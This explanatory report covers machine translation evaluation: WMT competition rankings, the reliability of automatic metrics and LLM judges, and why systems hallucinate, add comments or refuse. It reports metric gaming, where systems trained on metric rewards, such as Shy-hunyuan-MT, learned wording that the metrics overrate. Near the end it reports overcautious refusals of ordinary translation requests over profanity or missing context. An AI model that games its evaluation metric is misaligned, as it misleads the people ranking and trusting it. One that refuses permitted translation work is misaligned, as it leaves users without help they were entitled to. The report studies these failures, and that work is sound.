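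Smaller open models built or tuned for translation did worse. PseudoRef scored within about two points of the leading systems where it used a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points below them where it used one by TranslateGemma, Tencent's HY-MT or another such open model. Differences between the texts don't explain the gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on both groups. These results are worse for small models than the 2025 results were, but the models weren't the same, and an automatic score had chosen which of their translations people saw.

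### How averaging changes the ranking

PseudoRef scored 75.8 and ranked thirteenth when Kanojia and colleagues averaged by segment. When they averaged the same judgments of the same translations within each document first, and then across documents, it scored 67.4 and ranked twentieth.

The reason is that a spoken document was a single item, while a software document could contain as many as 37. Suppose a system translates one software document with 37 segments, each scoring 90, and one spoken document that scores 60. The average by segment is

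$$\frac{37 \times 90 + 60}{38} \approx 89.2,$$

while the average by document is

$$\frac{90 + 60}{2} = 75.$$

The real data have the same imbalance.

| Domain | Documents | Segments | Share of documents | Share of segments | PseudoRef's average per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 72 | 1,825 | 3% | 24% | 86.8 |
| News | 179 | 2,130 | 8% | 28% | 82.6 |
| Social media | 509 | 2,130 | 22% | 28% | 68.5 |
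| Speech | 1,516 | 1,516 | 66% | 20% | 63.2 |
| Education and fact-checking | 16 | 65 | 1% | 1% | 83.5 |

Speech, PseudoRef's worst domain, gets two-thirds of the weight when scores are averaged by document but a fifth when they are averaged by segment. Averaging by segment also gives almost a quarter of the weight to software, PseudoRef's best domain. Cohere's team weighted by segment in its own tests, following WMT's recommendation, because this makes the main domains count about equally. That's a sensible default for ranking general-purpose systems, but for subtitling videos, the row for speech is more useful than either average.

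Giving speech more weight favors human translators, which also explains why human post-editing moved from eighth place to second. On the texts it shared with PseudoRef, post-editing scored 83.4 on speech and 79.7 on everything else. Translation from scratch scored 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on the rest. Human translators therefore did about as well with speech as with writing, while PseudoRef was 14 to 20 points behind them on speech and only 2 to 4 points behind elsewhere.

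The best machine systems had less trouble with speech than PseudoRef. In Kanojia and colleagues' figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 78 to 80 on spoken documents. But it still did worse on documents that came with a video or a screenshot, averaging 74.7, compared with 88.6 on those with text alone. Some of the gap may come from the material itself, since social media posts are full of slang and half-finished sentences.

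The first place for human translators should also be treated with caution. Human translations existed in only six of the 16 pairs, so their average covers fewer languages and texts than Gemini's. A fair comparison would score human translations and Gemini's on the same segments. Kanojia and colleagues ran that kind of comparison only for PseudoRef, which was level with translation from scratch on software and with post-editing on news, but behind overall.

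### The dispute over human parity

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their Chinese-to-English system had reached human parity on news. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between annotators' scores for a system's translations of a test set and for human translations of the same set. The annotators were bilingual crowd workers, who scored the sentences one at a time.

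Two replies appeared within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators which translation was more faithful to the source, showing them either single sentences or whole articles. The translators had no significant preference on single sentences but preferred the human translation on whole articles. Some errors only show up in context, such as a name translated in two different ways. Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half of the Chinese test text had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier to translate back. The human translations were better on text first written in Chinese.

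The 2025 competition avoided most of the problems that made the 2018 claim premature. Every text was originally written in the source language, and the annotators, most of whom were professionals or had training, saw whole documents. Machines still beat the human translation in more than half the language pairs.

Another reason for care is that the reference is one translation, by one agency, under one set of instructions. Different sponsors paid for different languages, and Kocmi and colleagues note that the translations didn't go through the checks that a sworn translation or a published book would. For English to Russian, where Gemini led the human translation by 13 points, the agency's work may simply have been poor. Nine machine systems scored higher than the human translation, and two language models acting as judges gave the Russian references a lower average than those for any other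 language they checked.

The annotators also disagreed with one another. As a check, the organizers gave everyone working on a language the same set of passages. On these passages, the correlation between two annotators' scores averaged 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Collecting many judgments evens out random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a preference that most annotators share, such as one for translations that stay close to the source.

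In a second look at Serbian, a researcher with experience as a translator went through 40 documents in nine versions, marking errors and unusually idiomatic passages. Gemini was still clearly better than the human translation on errors, but the human version had more idiomatic passages, about 4.2% of its words compared with about 3.5% for Gemini. The most idiomatic version, at 5.7%, came from GemTrans, a system from the middle of the official ranking that also made many grammatical errors. This was one person's judgment of one language, but ordinary ESA scoring has no way to reward a good phrase in any language, so it favors careful, plain translations.

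An average doesn't show how bad the worst translations are. In 2026, 15% of PseudoRef's segments scored below 50, compared with 10.8% for human post-editing on the texts the two shared. Post-edited segments averaged fewer marked errors than translations from scratch (0.81 compared with 1.22) but slightly more major ones (0.36 compared with 0.30). Translators who correct a fluent draft may tidy the language but overlook some mistakes in meaning, though the figures for major errors are too close to show this by themselves.

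"Better than the reference" can therefore mean that annotators found fewer or milder errors in a system's output, on average and on these texts, than in a single agency translation. It doesn't show that the system is better than a good translator with time to revise, and it doesn't guarantee the quality of any particular document.

### Why an old test looks solved

Many developers report results on WMT24++, which pairs the English texts of the 2024 competition with human translations into 55 languages and dialects. It no longer separates good systems well. When Kocmi and colleagues tested Cohere's model on WMT24++, it scored 80.6 on the learned metric xCOMET, compared with 80.8 for Google Translate and 81.8 for DeepL. On the 2026 texts, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, Google Translate scored more than 13 points below the other two. The scoring method changed along with the texts, so the wider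 gap can't be attributed to the new texts alone.

Cohere also had human annotators score the same system on the 2024 and 2026 texts in nine languages. The share of segments with at least one major error was 15.8% for the 2024 texts and 24.0% for the 2026 texts. It rose steeply for German (22.9% to 37.1%) and Mexican Spanish (14.2% to 34.9%), hardly changed for Italian, and fell for Korean (29.9% to 19.3%). The two rounds took place in different months with somewhat different annotators, which may explain some of these changes. But the overall increase is large enough that the 2026 texts are probably harder.

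Cohere's team calls the 2024 test "nearly solved" for widely spoken languages, which is true only in a narrow sense. A system that makes a major error in about one segment out of six is not ready to translate medicine leaflets. But the test can no longer rank systems reliably. With 998 segments, chance alone shifts a 15% error rate by about 1.1 percentage points either way, which can easily hide a real one-point difference between two systems. Their order can then depend on which wordings the metric scores higher.

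Systems have more chances to make mistakes on the 2026 texts, which may require them to follow an instruction about tone, understand a conversation between several people, or work from a faulty transcript. Software text was the easiest part, both for Cohere's annotators and in Kanojia and colleagues' analysis.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected remaining errors by asking volunteers for texts that current systems get wrong. Each volunteer also supplied a correct translation and rules describing the mistake to look for. The organizers accepted an example only if most of the systems shown, usually at least eight out of ten, broke a rule and a second volunteer agreed that the example was fair. One example is an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-meter world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated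 "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses.

On 911 of the hardest examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 40%, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third, and Google Translate between 1% and 4%, depending on which language model checked the rules. These pass rates don't measure how often a typical user meets an error, because the volunteers kept only examples that most systems had already failed. But they show that strong systems still do much better than weak ones on hard examples.

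Zouhar and colleagues also had 22 bilingual annotators score a sample of 317 examples. Before seeing the rules, the annotators gave the human translations an average of 81.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.0 and Google Translate 39.4. After reading the rules, they gave the human translations 90.8 and Gemini 68.1. The person who wrote each rule had also written the human translation, so the second comparison favors the human translations. But the change in scores also suggests that annotators can miss a serious error until someone points it out. If so, ordinary human scoring may make the best systems look closer to human translators than they are.

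The systems also rarely anticipated their mistakes, though they could usually avoid them once warned. When the researchers put the rules into the prompt, the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%, although some rules reveal the answer, for example by explaining that "babka" means a pastry in this sentence. When the models had to write their own rules before translating, the rate reached only 12.9%.

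## Can automatic quality scores be trusted?

The automatic scores developers rely on are fairly good at telling broken translations from usable ones, but much worse at telling a good translation from a slightly better one. They can also be badly misleading when a developer has trained a system to score well on them.

### How the scores work

The oldest kind measures overlap with a reference translation. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, finds the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If these shares are $p_1$ to $p_4$, the output has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, then

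$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min(1, e^{1-r/c}).$$

The factor $B$ penalizes short output. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the easy words.

Suppose the reference for the tablets sentence is "No tome más de dos comprimidos al día". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, BLEU gives these scores:

| Output | Fault | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
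| Tome más de dos comprimidos al día | "Not" is missing | 86.7 |
| No tome más de dos comprimidos al día con las comidas | "With meals" is invented | 67.9 |
| No tome más de dos pastillas al día | None ("pastillas" also means tablets) | 59.5 |
| No tome más de dos | "Tablets a day" is missing | 54.9 |
| No tome más de doce comprimidos al día | "Twelve" instead of "two" | 50.0 |

The translation that reverses the instruction scores highest, and the only correct one comes third. BLEU was designed for averages over many sentences, where such scoring errors partly cancel out. A related score, chrF, compares sequences of characters instead of words, so "comprimido" partly matches "comprimidos" in the reference.

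Among the learned metrics, COMET turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers and computes a score from all three, so it can treat "pastillas" and "comprimidos" as near equivalents. MetricX predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. xCOMET gives a score and highlights likely errors. MetricX and xCOMET can run without a reference, and CometKiwi always does, which makes it a quality estimation metric.

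An LLM judge is a general language model with a prompt that asks for a score or a list of errors. For example, in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) prompt GPT-4.1 mini three times: once with the source and the translation to find errors of meaning, once with the translation alone to find bad grammar or style, and once with the whole translated document to find inconsistent names and terms. The model rates each error from 1 to 4, and the score is minus the sum of the ratings. A passage with errors rated 2, 1 and 3 scores −6, and one with no errors scores 0.

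### How researchers test the metrics

Each year WMT compares automatic scores with the human scores from its translation competition. One test checks whether the automatic and human scores rank each pair of systems in the same order, with more weight on pairs where the difference is clear. A harder test checks whether they rank two translations of the same passage in the same order.

In the 2025 round, the two tests gave very different results. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, used as a judge, agreed best with people on systems, scoring 0.849, where guessing would give about 0.5. On single passages, its agreement was only 0.489. As a control, the organizers included a metric that uses only the translation, not the source or the reference. It scored 0.494 on single passages, so GPT-4.1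 gained no advantage there from being able to check the meaning.

Surprisingly, chrF beat the learned metrics on both tests, scoring 0.789 for systems and 0.554 for passages, compared with 0.709 and 0.539 for COMET. Lavie and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. The texts were longer and harder than in earlier years, and the languages more varied, so they differed more from the learned metrics' training data. But overlap scores depend on a good reference. Agreement for BLEU and chrF was about 0.15 lower in language pairs where annotators ranked the human reference poorly than in pairs where they ranked it first.

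### The system that was trained on its own exam

The organizers of the 2025 competition published an automatic ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), before the human results were ready. For most languages, they put five scores on a common scale and averaged them. Three scores came from learned metrics and two from LLM judges. In this ranking, the small model Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every human-evaluated language pair except English to Bhojpuri.

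When human annotators judged the translations, it reached the top group in only three of the 16 language pairs. The table compares it with a strong rival in two languages.

| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic: GPT-4.1 | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.639 | 0.574 |
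| MetricX (closer to 0 is better) | −5.7 | −7.8 | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Human annotators | 3.2 | 77.0 | 87.1 | 88.7 |

All three learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead in both languages, while both LLM judges ranked it behind. The judges' order was correct, although GPT-4.1 was scoring its own translations in Arabic. But the judges gave scores of 75 and 76 to Arabic output that people scored at 3.2. People probably scored it so low because it was in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect.

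Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT leads because of how it was trained. Its developers used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a larger version of xCOMET and from an LLM judge that used the same kind of prompt as the two LLM judges in the ranking. Every metric makes mistakes, so training on one rewards translations it overrates as well as those that are actually better. Suppose one translation deserves 80 and another 84, but the metric overrates the first by 7 points and underrates the second by 1. The scores are then 87 and 83, and training makes the worse translation more likely. After many thousands of such comparisons, the model has learned to use wording that the metric overrates. A related metric used for the final ranking is likely to overrate the same wording.

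Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system. In ten language pairs, it was the best of the small, openly released entries. Its automatic scores were misleading mainly about how it compared with other strong systems.

Lavie and colleagues repeated their test of the metrics using only translation systems that were unlikely to have been tuned on a metric. COMET's agreement with human judgments rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the figures for chrF and GPT-4.1 moved by less than 0.01. COMET still scored below both, so tuning explains only part of its poor result.

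### Fluent text in the wrong language

Using a metric to choose among draft translations can also do harm, even if nobody has trained a model on that metric. Kanojia and colleagues found this while building PseudoRef, their set of machine-made reference translations. They had up to 26 candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents. Their first method ranked each document's candidates by MetricX and by CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank.

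A language identification program then labeled 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, but nine of these were Indonesian translations it had mistaken for Malay, which leaves about 145. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. In each case the metrics gave a higher score to fluent text in a language with more training data than to a correct translation.

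The metrics can give high scores to translations in the wrong language because they usually receive only the texts, with no label for the language the user asked for. A good Russian translation of an English sentence has the right meaning and reads well, even if the user asked for another language. Untranslated English can score much lower. When Kocmi and colleagues gave CometKiwi a copy of the source in place of a translation, the score was 0.23, compared with 0.55 for the human reference.

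Minimum Bayes risk selection among the top candidates still left 87 documents in the wrong language, since several of them could be in Russian. Kanojia and colleagues instead changed the score itself. For each candidate $c$, they computed

$$F(c) = \frac{x(c) - \mu}{\sigma} - \lambda\, p(c).$$

Here $x(c)$ is the MetricX score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the document's candidates. If the identification program labels the candidate as being in the wrong language, $p(c)$ is its confidence in that label; otherwise $p(c)$ is 0. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and the team used 3.

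One of the documents was a piece of film dialogue to be translated into Kazakh, for which $\mu$ was −8.42 and $\sigma$ was 8.21. The candidate with the best score on all three metrics, including xCOMET, was in Russian. Its MetricX error was 1.65, compared with 2.58 for a Kazakh candidate from Gemini. Without the penalty, the Russian text wins:

$$\frac{-1.65 + 8.42}{8.21} \approx 0.82, \qquad \frac{-2.58 + 8.42}{8.21} \approx 0.71.$$

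The program identified the first text as Russian with full confidence, so the penalty lowers that text's score to 0.82 − 3 = −2.18, and the Kazakh text ranks above it with 0.71.

This method chose 162 documents in the wrong language with $\lambda$ at 0, 12 with $\lambda$ at 1, and none with $\lambda$ at 3. The penalty depends on the language identification program, and it lowered the scores of some correct Indonesian translations. A program that can't distinguish Egyptian from standard Arabic would not have caught the failure in the 2025 competition.

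### When MetricX chose the weaker model

Human raters gave PseudoRef low scores on translations from the smaller open models, which showed that removing the wrong languages didn't make the remaining choices good. Kanojia and colleagues compared the human scores with MetricX scores for each of the seven model families.

| Model family | Human score | MetricX error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
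| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0 | 5.06 |
| Aya Expanse | 67.1 | 12.53 |
| Tower-Plus | 63.9 | 9.51 |
| EuroLLM | 62.6 | 13.03 |
| TranslateGemma | 54.1 | 4.63 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 52.8 | 5.40 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. TranslateGemma has the best MetricX score and nearly the worst human score. Its developers had used MetricX as a training reward, so it may have the same problem as Shy-hunyuan-MT.

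The figure of 0.07 is rough because there are only seven families and the columns cover different translations. People scored only the translations that PseudoRef used, while the MetricX averages also include failed attempts, of which Aya and EuroLLM had many. A fairer check splits the documents by whether MetricX gave its best score to an open model or to one of the two commercial ones. In the 1,579 documents where MetricX scored an open model best, PseudoRef averaged 69.8, 11 points below Gemini's competition entry on the same texts. In the other 713, PseudoRef averaged 83.1, about one point below Gemini's entry.

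Even so, PseudoRef worked about as well as human references for ranking systems. When the team ranked 30 systems by chrF overlap, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.83 using PseudoRef and 0.82 using human references. A mediocre reference can still show which systems are better on average, because its faults affect them all. This doesn't hold for a system that helped write the references. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of them and had the highest overlap of any system, but human annotators ranked it eighth.

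### Are LLM judges better?

In the 2026 round of WMT's metric tests, LLM judges clearly outperformed the older learned metrics. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results for eight language pairs. For single passages, the tests now measure how well the differences between a metric's scores for two translations of the same text correlate with the differences between human scores.

| Metric | Type | Agreement on systems | Correlation on passages |
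|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET | Learned | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Learned | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi | Quality estimation | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The LLM judges did this without a reference translation. Their lead is largest on single passages, where LLM judges had done badly the year before. The judges are newer models, but WMT also changed the measure, so it's hard to say how much they improved. The much simpler chrF was not far behind at ranking whole systems.

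Tencent's *Hy-MT3* also tests its own method, TransRubric, on the same data. TransRubric gives a judge the source, the translation, the user's instructions and a list of things to check. The judge notes each problem with its type and severity, then scores the translation from 0 to 100. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the method reached 0.744 on passages and 0.920 on systems, so the checklist added very little to what the same model achieved with WMT's own prompt. The test doesn't cover the DeepSeek and Qwen judges used for most of the paper's other results, including the comparison of models with and without thinking.

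The team compared those two judges with people. Ten annotators and TransRubric scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. The scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points across the annotators and 3.3 points across ten runs of TransRubric. The smaller spread shows that TransRubric is consistent, but it could still make the same mistake every time. To measure accuracy, the team checked how often each rater preferred whichever of two translations had the higher score after expert revision. TransRubric did so 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for the annotators and 61.3% for the best of them.

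LLM judges also have biases. FACET, the system built on GPT-4.1 mini, gave human post-edited translations an average rank of 1.3 in the 2026 competition, and human translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3. In Kanojia and colleagues' analysis of the human scores, translation from scratch came first. Before the human scores were out, Kim and colleagues had suggested that their judge might prefer polished text or might penalize translators who depart from the source's structure. The human scores make the second explanation more likely. Another possible cause is that FACET checked spoken material against the automatic transcript, while WMT's annotators watched the video. FACET would therefore have penalized a translator who corrected an error in the transcript.

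### Missing text

A metric can detect an omission only by comparing the output with the source or a reference, because an omission leaves nothing in the output to mark as wrong. BLEU does this crudely, by comparing lengths. In the tablets example, losing three words lowered the score more than adding three, but losing the single word "not" lowered it very little.

CometKiwi, which compares the translation with the source, does give lower scores when large parts are missing. Kocmi and colleagues cut off the ends of human translations and scored what was left. The complete texts scored 0.55, the first three quarters 0.45, the first half 0.38 and the first quarter 0.32. These cuts are much larger than a missing "not" or a dropped condition, so the test is weak evidence of whether CometKiwi detects the omissions that are hardest for a reader to notice.

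Averaging makes small losses even harder to see. If 19 sentences in a document score 90 and one scores 40, the average is 87.5, which looks like a good translation. Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, tested eight metrics on French, Spanish and German documents that they had damaged on purpose. They removed, repeated or shuffled about a fifth of the sentences in some documents, and in others made changes that only show up in context, such as switching between past tenses. They conclude that none of the metrics really captured whether a document was coherent. Giving the metrics more text at once didn't solve the problem, because the LLM-based ones worked only on short inputs. Scoring about three sentences at a time worked best.

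### What a score is good for

Automatic scores are most useful for finding broken output. Across all of Kanojia and colleagues' candidate translations, the three metrics correlated strongly with one another (0.79 to 0.87), mainly because they all gave low scores to unusable text.

Metrics still miss some very bad translations. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could pick out translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, where many of these translations were in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, GPT-4.1 reached 74% and a second human annotator 86%. For Egyptian Arabic, the figures were 84% and 98%. A metric that had no access to the translations reached 76% for Arabic because so many of them were bad. A separate check of the language and script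 takes little computation and catches some of what the metrics miss.

Ranking systems by an automatic score is reasonable when the gap is large and neither system was trained on that score or a similar one. In the 2025 data, a BLEU lead of 0.87 points was usually statistically significant, meaning that BLEU would rank the systems in the same order on another sample of similar texts. But the lead had to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human scores would also differ significantly. For GPT-4.1 as a judge, the corresponding leads were 1.5 and 6.1 points. Many claimed improvements in translation research are smaller than that.

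Where the gap is small, a metric can still reduce the amount of human scoring needed. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a small human sample to correct the metric's bias. Suppose a metric scores two systems on 1,000 texts and puts system A ahead by 6 points. On another 100 texts, which people have also scored, the metric puts A ahead by 5 points but people put it ahead by only 1. The metric therefore overstates A's lead by about 4 points, and the corrected estimate is

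$$6 + (1 - 5) = 2.$$

The full method also adjusts how much weight the metric gets. When far more texts have only automatic scores than have human scores, the share of human work saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and the human score differences. A correlation of 0.6 would save about 36%. The correction only works if the human-scored texts are representative of the rest. It estimates an average difference between systems, so it can't show whether any one translation is right.

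Automatic scores are least reliable for certifying a single sentence. On 2025 translations, Kanojia and colleagues found that MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET picked the better of two translations of the same passage only 56% to 58% of the time. xCOMET also highlights suspected errors, but these were no more dependable. On good translations, it marked 6.8 errors per paragraph, while a human annotator marked 0.7. Even in documents where annotators found at least one error, only a fifth of xCOMET's marks overlapped with a human's, and it missed more than half of the errors people marked. An app that showed these marks to a patient or an asylum seeker would mostly warn them about words that were translated correctly.

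## Why do translation systems invent text, refuse, or answer instead of translating?

When the source text has too little influence on a translation system's choice of words, the output can be fluent but unrelated to the source. Conventional systems usually produced an unrelated sentence or endless repetition. Language models are more likely to write in the wrong language, add a comment, refuse to translate the text or reply to it.

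### Hallucination in conventional systems

The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, gives an extreme example in *Experiments with machine translation*. A neural system received a Marathi sentence in which the UN human rights office in Colombia said it was following the situation of some strikers and calling for dialogue. The English output was about children in the United States and a branch office of Jehovah's Witnesses. Researchers call this detached output, and the other typical failure was the loop, or oscillatory hallucination, in which a system repeated a word or phrase over and over.

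One cause was bad training data. Developers used automatic tools to gather many of their translation pairs from the web, and some of the pairs didn't match. In 2021 Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt added mismatched pairs to the data they used to train systems. Depending on the pattern of the mismatches, the systems produced text unrelated to the source or repeated the same phrases. The problem also grew when developers trained one system on another's translations.

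The Jehovah's Witnesses text probably came from training data too, since religious publications supply much of the translated text in many smaller languages. Language models may have the same problem. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports religious themes in many of the hallucinations they produced when translating from Dinka and Kanuri.

Unfamiliar input could also cause hallucinations. In 2018 Lee and colleagues showed that adding a single word to the source could turn a good translation into an unrelated one. Raunak and colleagues later found that this was most likely to happen with sentences the system had memorized in training.

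Once a decoder had made a mistake, its own output could lead it to make more. In training, it always continued a correct human translation, but in use it continued its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose a bad scan garbles everything after "Do not take" in the tablets sentence. The decoder writes "No tome" but has little source text to guide the next word. It might continue with "No tome fotos en el museo" ("Do not take photos in the museum"), which is good Spanish, and each word makes the next more probable. Loops develop in the same way, because a phrase that has just appeared twice is likely to appear a third time.

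In 2022 Guerreiro, Voita and Martins published 3,415 labelled translations from a German-to-English system. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, took 380 hallucinations from this set and found that 104 were the same sentence, "The staff were very friendly and helpful". The translations came from a real system, although Vasileva and Sim thought the data looked artificial. A decoder that gets little information from the source could plausibly produce a stock phrase from hotel reviews.

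### How language models lose the task

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro et al., 2023) compared conventional multilingual systems with ChatGPT. The conventional systems hallucinated mostly in languages with little training data and when translating out of English. ChatGPT's failures were mainly output in the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. In one Lithuanian example, ChatGPT restated the request and then copied the English sentence. In a Vietnamese example, it replied that the sentence was in English and so could not be translated.

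Such outputs mention or repeat the source, so the model is still using the text but seems not to be treating it as something to translate. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found signs of a separate internal signal for the task of translating in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. They used sparse autoencoders, which convert the activity in one layer of a network into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is called a feature.

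One research team found 1,004 features active in at least 60% of a sample of translation prompts. They kept the 45 that pushed the model's internal state in nearly the same direction. Doubling the strength of just one of these features reduced hallucinations in all four languages tested. The team also counted output in the wrong language, empty output and refusals as hallucinations.

| English into | Hallucination rate, model unchanged | Hallucination rate, one feature doubled |
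|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% |

The team had found the feature using only English-to-Chinese prompts, so it seems to represent translation in general. Switching off the aligned features in one late layer raised the rate for Chinese by 48 percentage points. But doubling the feature also made the model write more introductory phrases before its translations. The findings carried over to a larger Gemma model but not to Llama.

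### How often large models fail

Larger models fail much less often. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four commercial models translate about 4 million English texts, each into one of 11 widely spoken languages. Three LLM judges flagged suspect translations, and professional linguists reviewed those flagged by at least two judges. The linguists confirmed 5,435 cases of wrong-language output, untranslated text, repetition or invented additions, about one in 3,000 of the 16 million translations. The true rate could be higher, because the linguists did not review the other translations. The rate peaked at about 0.24% for texts under 50 characters, was lowest between 100 and 499 characters, and rose again for longer texts.

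The mix of failures varied by model. Wrong-language output made up 69% of GPT-4o mini's cases and 67% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, while 69% of Qwen3-Max's cases were invented additions. In one addition, the English speaker "got" a television box for upstairs, but in the Chinese translation, the speaker bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

When a model translated into the wrong language, it often used one similar to the language requested, such as Spanish instead of Portuguese or Chinese instead of Japanese. Chinese and Japanese share many characters. A very short source text may give the model little basis for choosing between similar languages. Once the model starts in the wrong language, it becomes more likely to continue in it. Learned metrics don't reliably detect this mistake.

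Some of these cases may be false alarms. One of Wu and colleagues' examples is a heading about small arms followed by two dates. They count the output as Chinese, but the same characters are also correct Japanese. Japanese had 784 cases, the second-highest of any language, and short headings like this one could account for some of them.

The team then gave the 5,435 source texts to 17 models, which failed on 33% to 84% of them. These figures don't show how often users encounter failures, because every text had already made at least one model fail. The ranking is also doubtful, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had two of the three lowest failure rates, were also two of the three judges.

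### Comments, guesses and useful explanations

Vasileva and Sim, who work for the machine translation vendor Language Weaver, noticed that their quality-estimation models were giving good scores to translations with extra text. They sorted the additions into four categories by how far the output departs from the source.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Oscillatory | The Italian word for "wait", repeated over and over |
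| Detached | An apology for not translating the text, in place of a translation |
| Partially detached | "Certainly!" and an introductory phrase, followed by the translation |
| Minimally detached | "North Korea's" in a Dutch translation where the English had only "its" |

Small additions are the hardest to find, and some are good translation. Human translators often spell out what the original readers would have known, a practice called explicitation. Vasileva and Sim found language models doing the same in Italian translations. One expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales", and another turned a British "A&E" into "pronto soccorso", the Italian for an emergency room. "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner".

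An addition like this is legitimate if the source already implies it and the new reader needs it. "New South Wales" clearly qualifies because it only spells out the abbreviation. "Shop" is right only if the rest of the text shows that Al runs a shop, not a bar or a garage. "North Korea's" is a guess about whose missile program the speaker meant. The full document might confirm it, but a diplomat may have chosen "its" deliberately. Vasileva and Sim also point out that the right amount of explanation depends on the genre, the client's instructions and the audience. A program that checks one sentence at a time has none of this information.

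Comments about the translation are easier to judge, since a reader who asked only for a translation rarely wants them. How often they appear depends heavily on the prompt. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *TransClean*, had 12 openly available models translate 66,000 sentences in 22 language pairs with up to three prompts. One prompt gave just the names of the languages and the text. Another asked for a translation, and the last also told the model to "only output the target text". A simple program flagged explanations and wrong-language text, with these results for seven of the models:

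| Model | Language names only | Request to translate | Request for the translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | not tested | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.6% | 28.1% | 9.1% |
| T5Gemma XL | 46.3% | 27.6% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| Tower-Plus 72B | 5.2% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The rates of about 3% in the last column are probably too high. With that prompt, the program found explanations in 2.6% to 3.3% of the output from ten of the 12 models. Such different models are unlikely to have such similar rates. The program searched for words such as "explanation", so it may have been flagging the same harmless sentences each time. It also classified 32% of Gemma's output under the first two prompts as being in the wrong language, but most of this may have been correct translations followed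 by long English comments.

Explanations were the most common addition, at roughly a third of the total, followed by alternative translations (15%) and off-topic replies (12%). A language model estimated these shares. *FilBench* (2025) examined 100 cases where GPT-4o failed at Filipino writing tasks, including translation. Overgeneration accounted for 47, failure to follow instructions for 34 and hallucination for 19.

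Removing the extra text is harder than finding it. On real examples, Qian and Scherrer's best extraction method, a Qwen model told to return only the translation, recovered exactly the right text 52% of the time. On artificial examples, it succeeded 90% of the time with stray labels and punctuation but only 18% with explanations, alternatives and similar material. Their scoring counted any difference in wording as a failure, so some of the misses were harmless. Extraction can also change translations that had nothing to remove. Another model, Aya Expanse, reworded about 40% of them.

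### Refusals

Developers train general-purpose models to decline harmful requests, and a threat or an obscene joke in a translation prompt can look like one, even if the user only wants to know what it means. In output from the 2024 WMT competition, Vasileva and Sim found refusals over profanity, threats and copyright. Because of a swear word, one model declined to translate a complaint about a file that wouldn't open, and offered to translate a politer version. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) records refusals for less obvious reasons, such as a phrase having too little context or a segment being only a web link.

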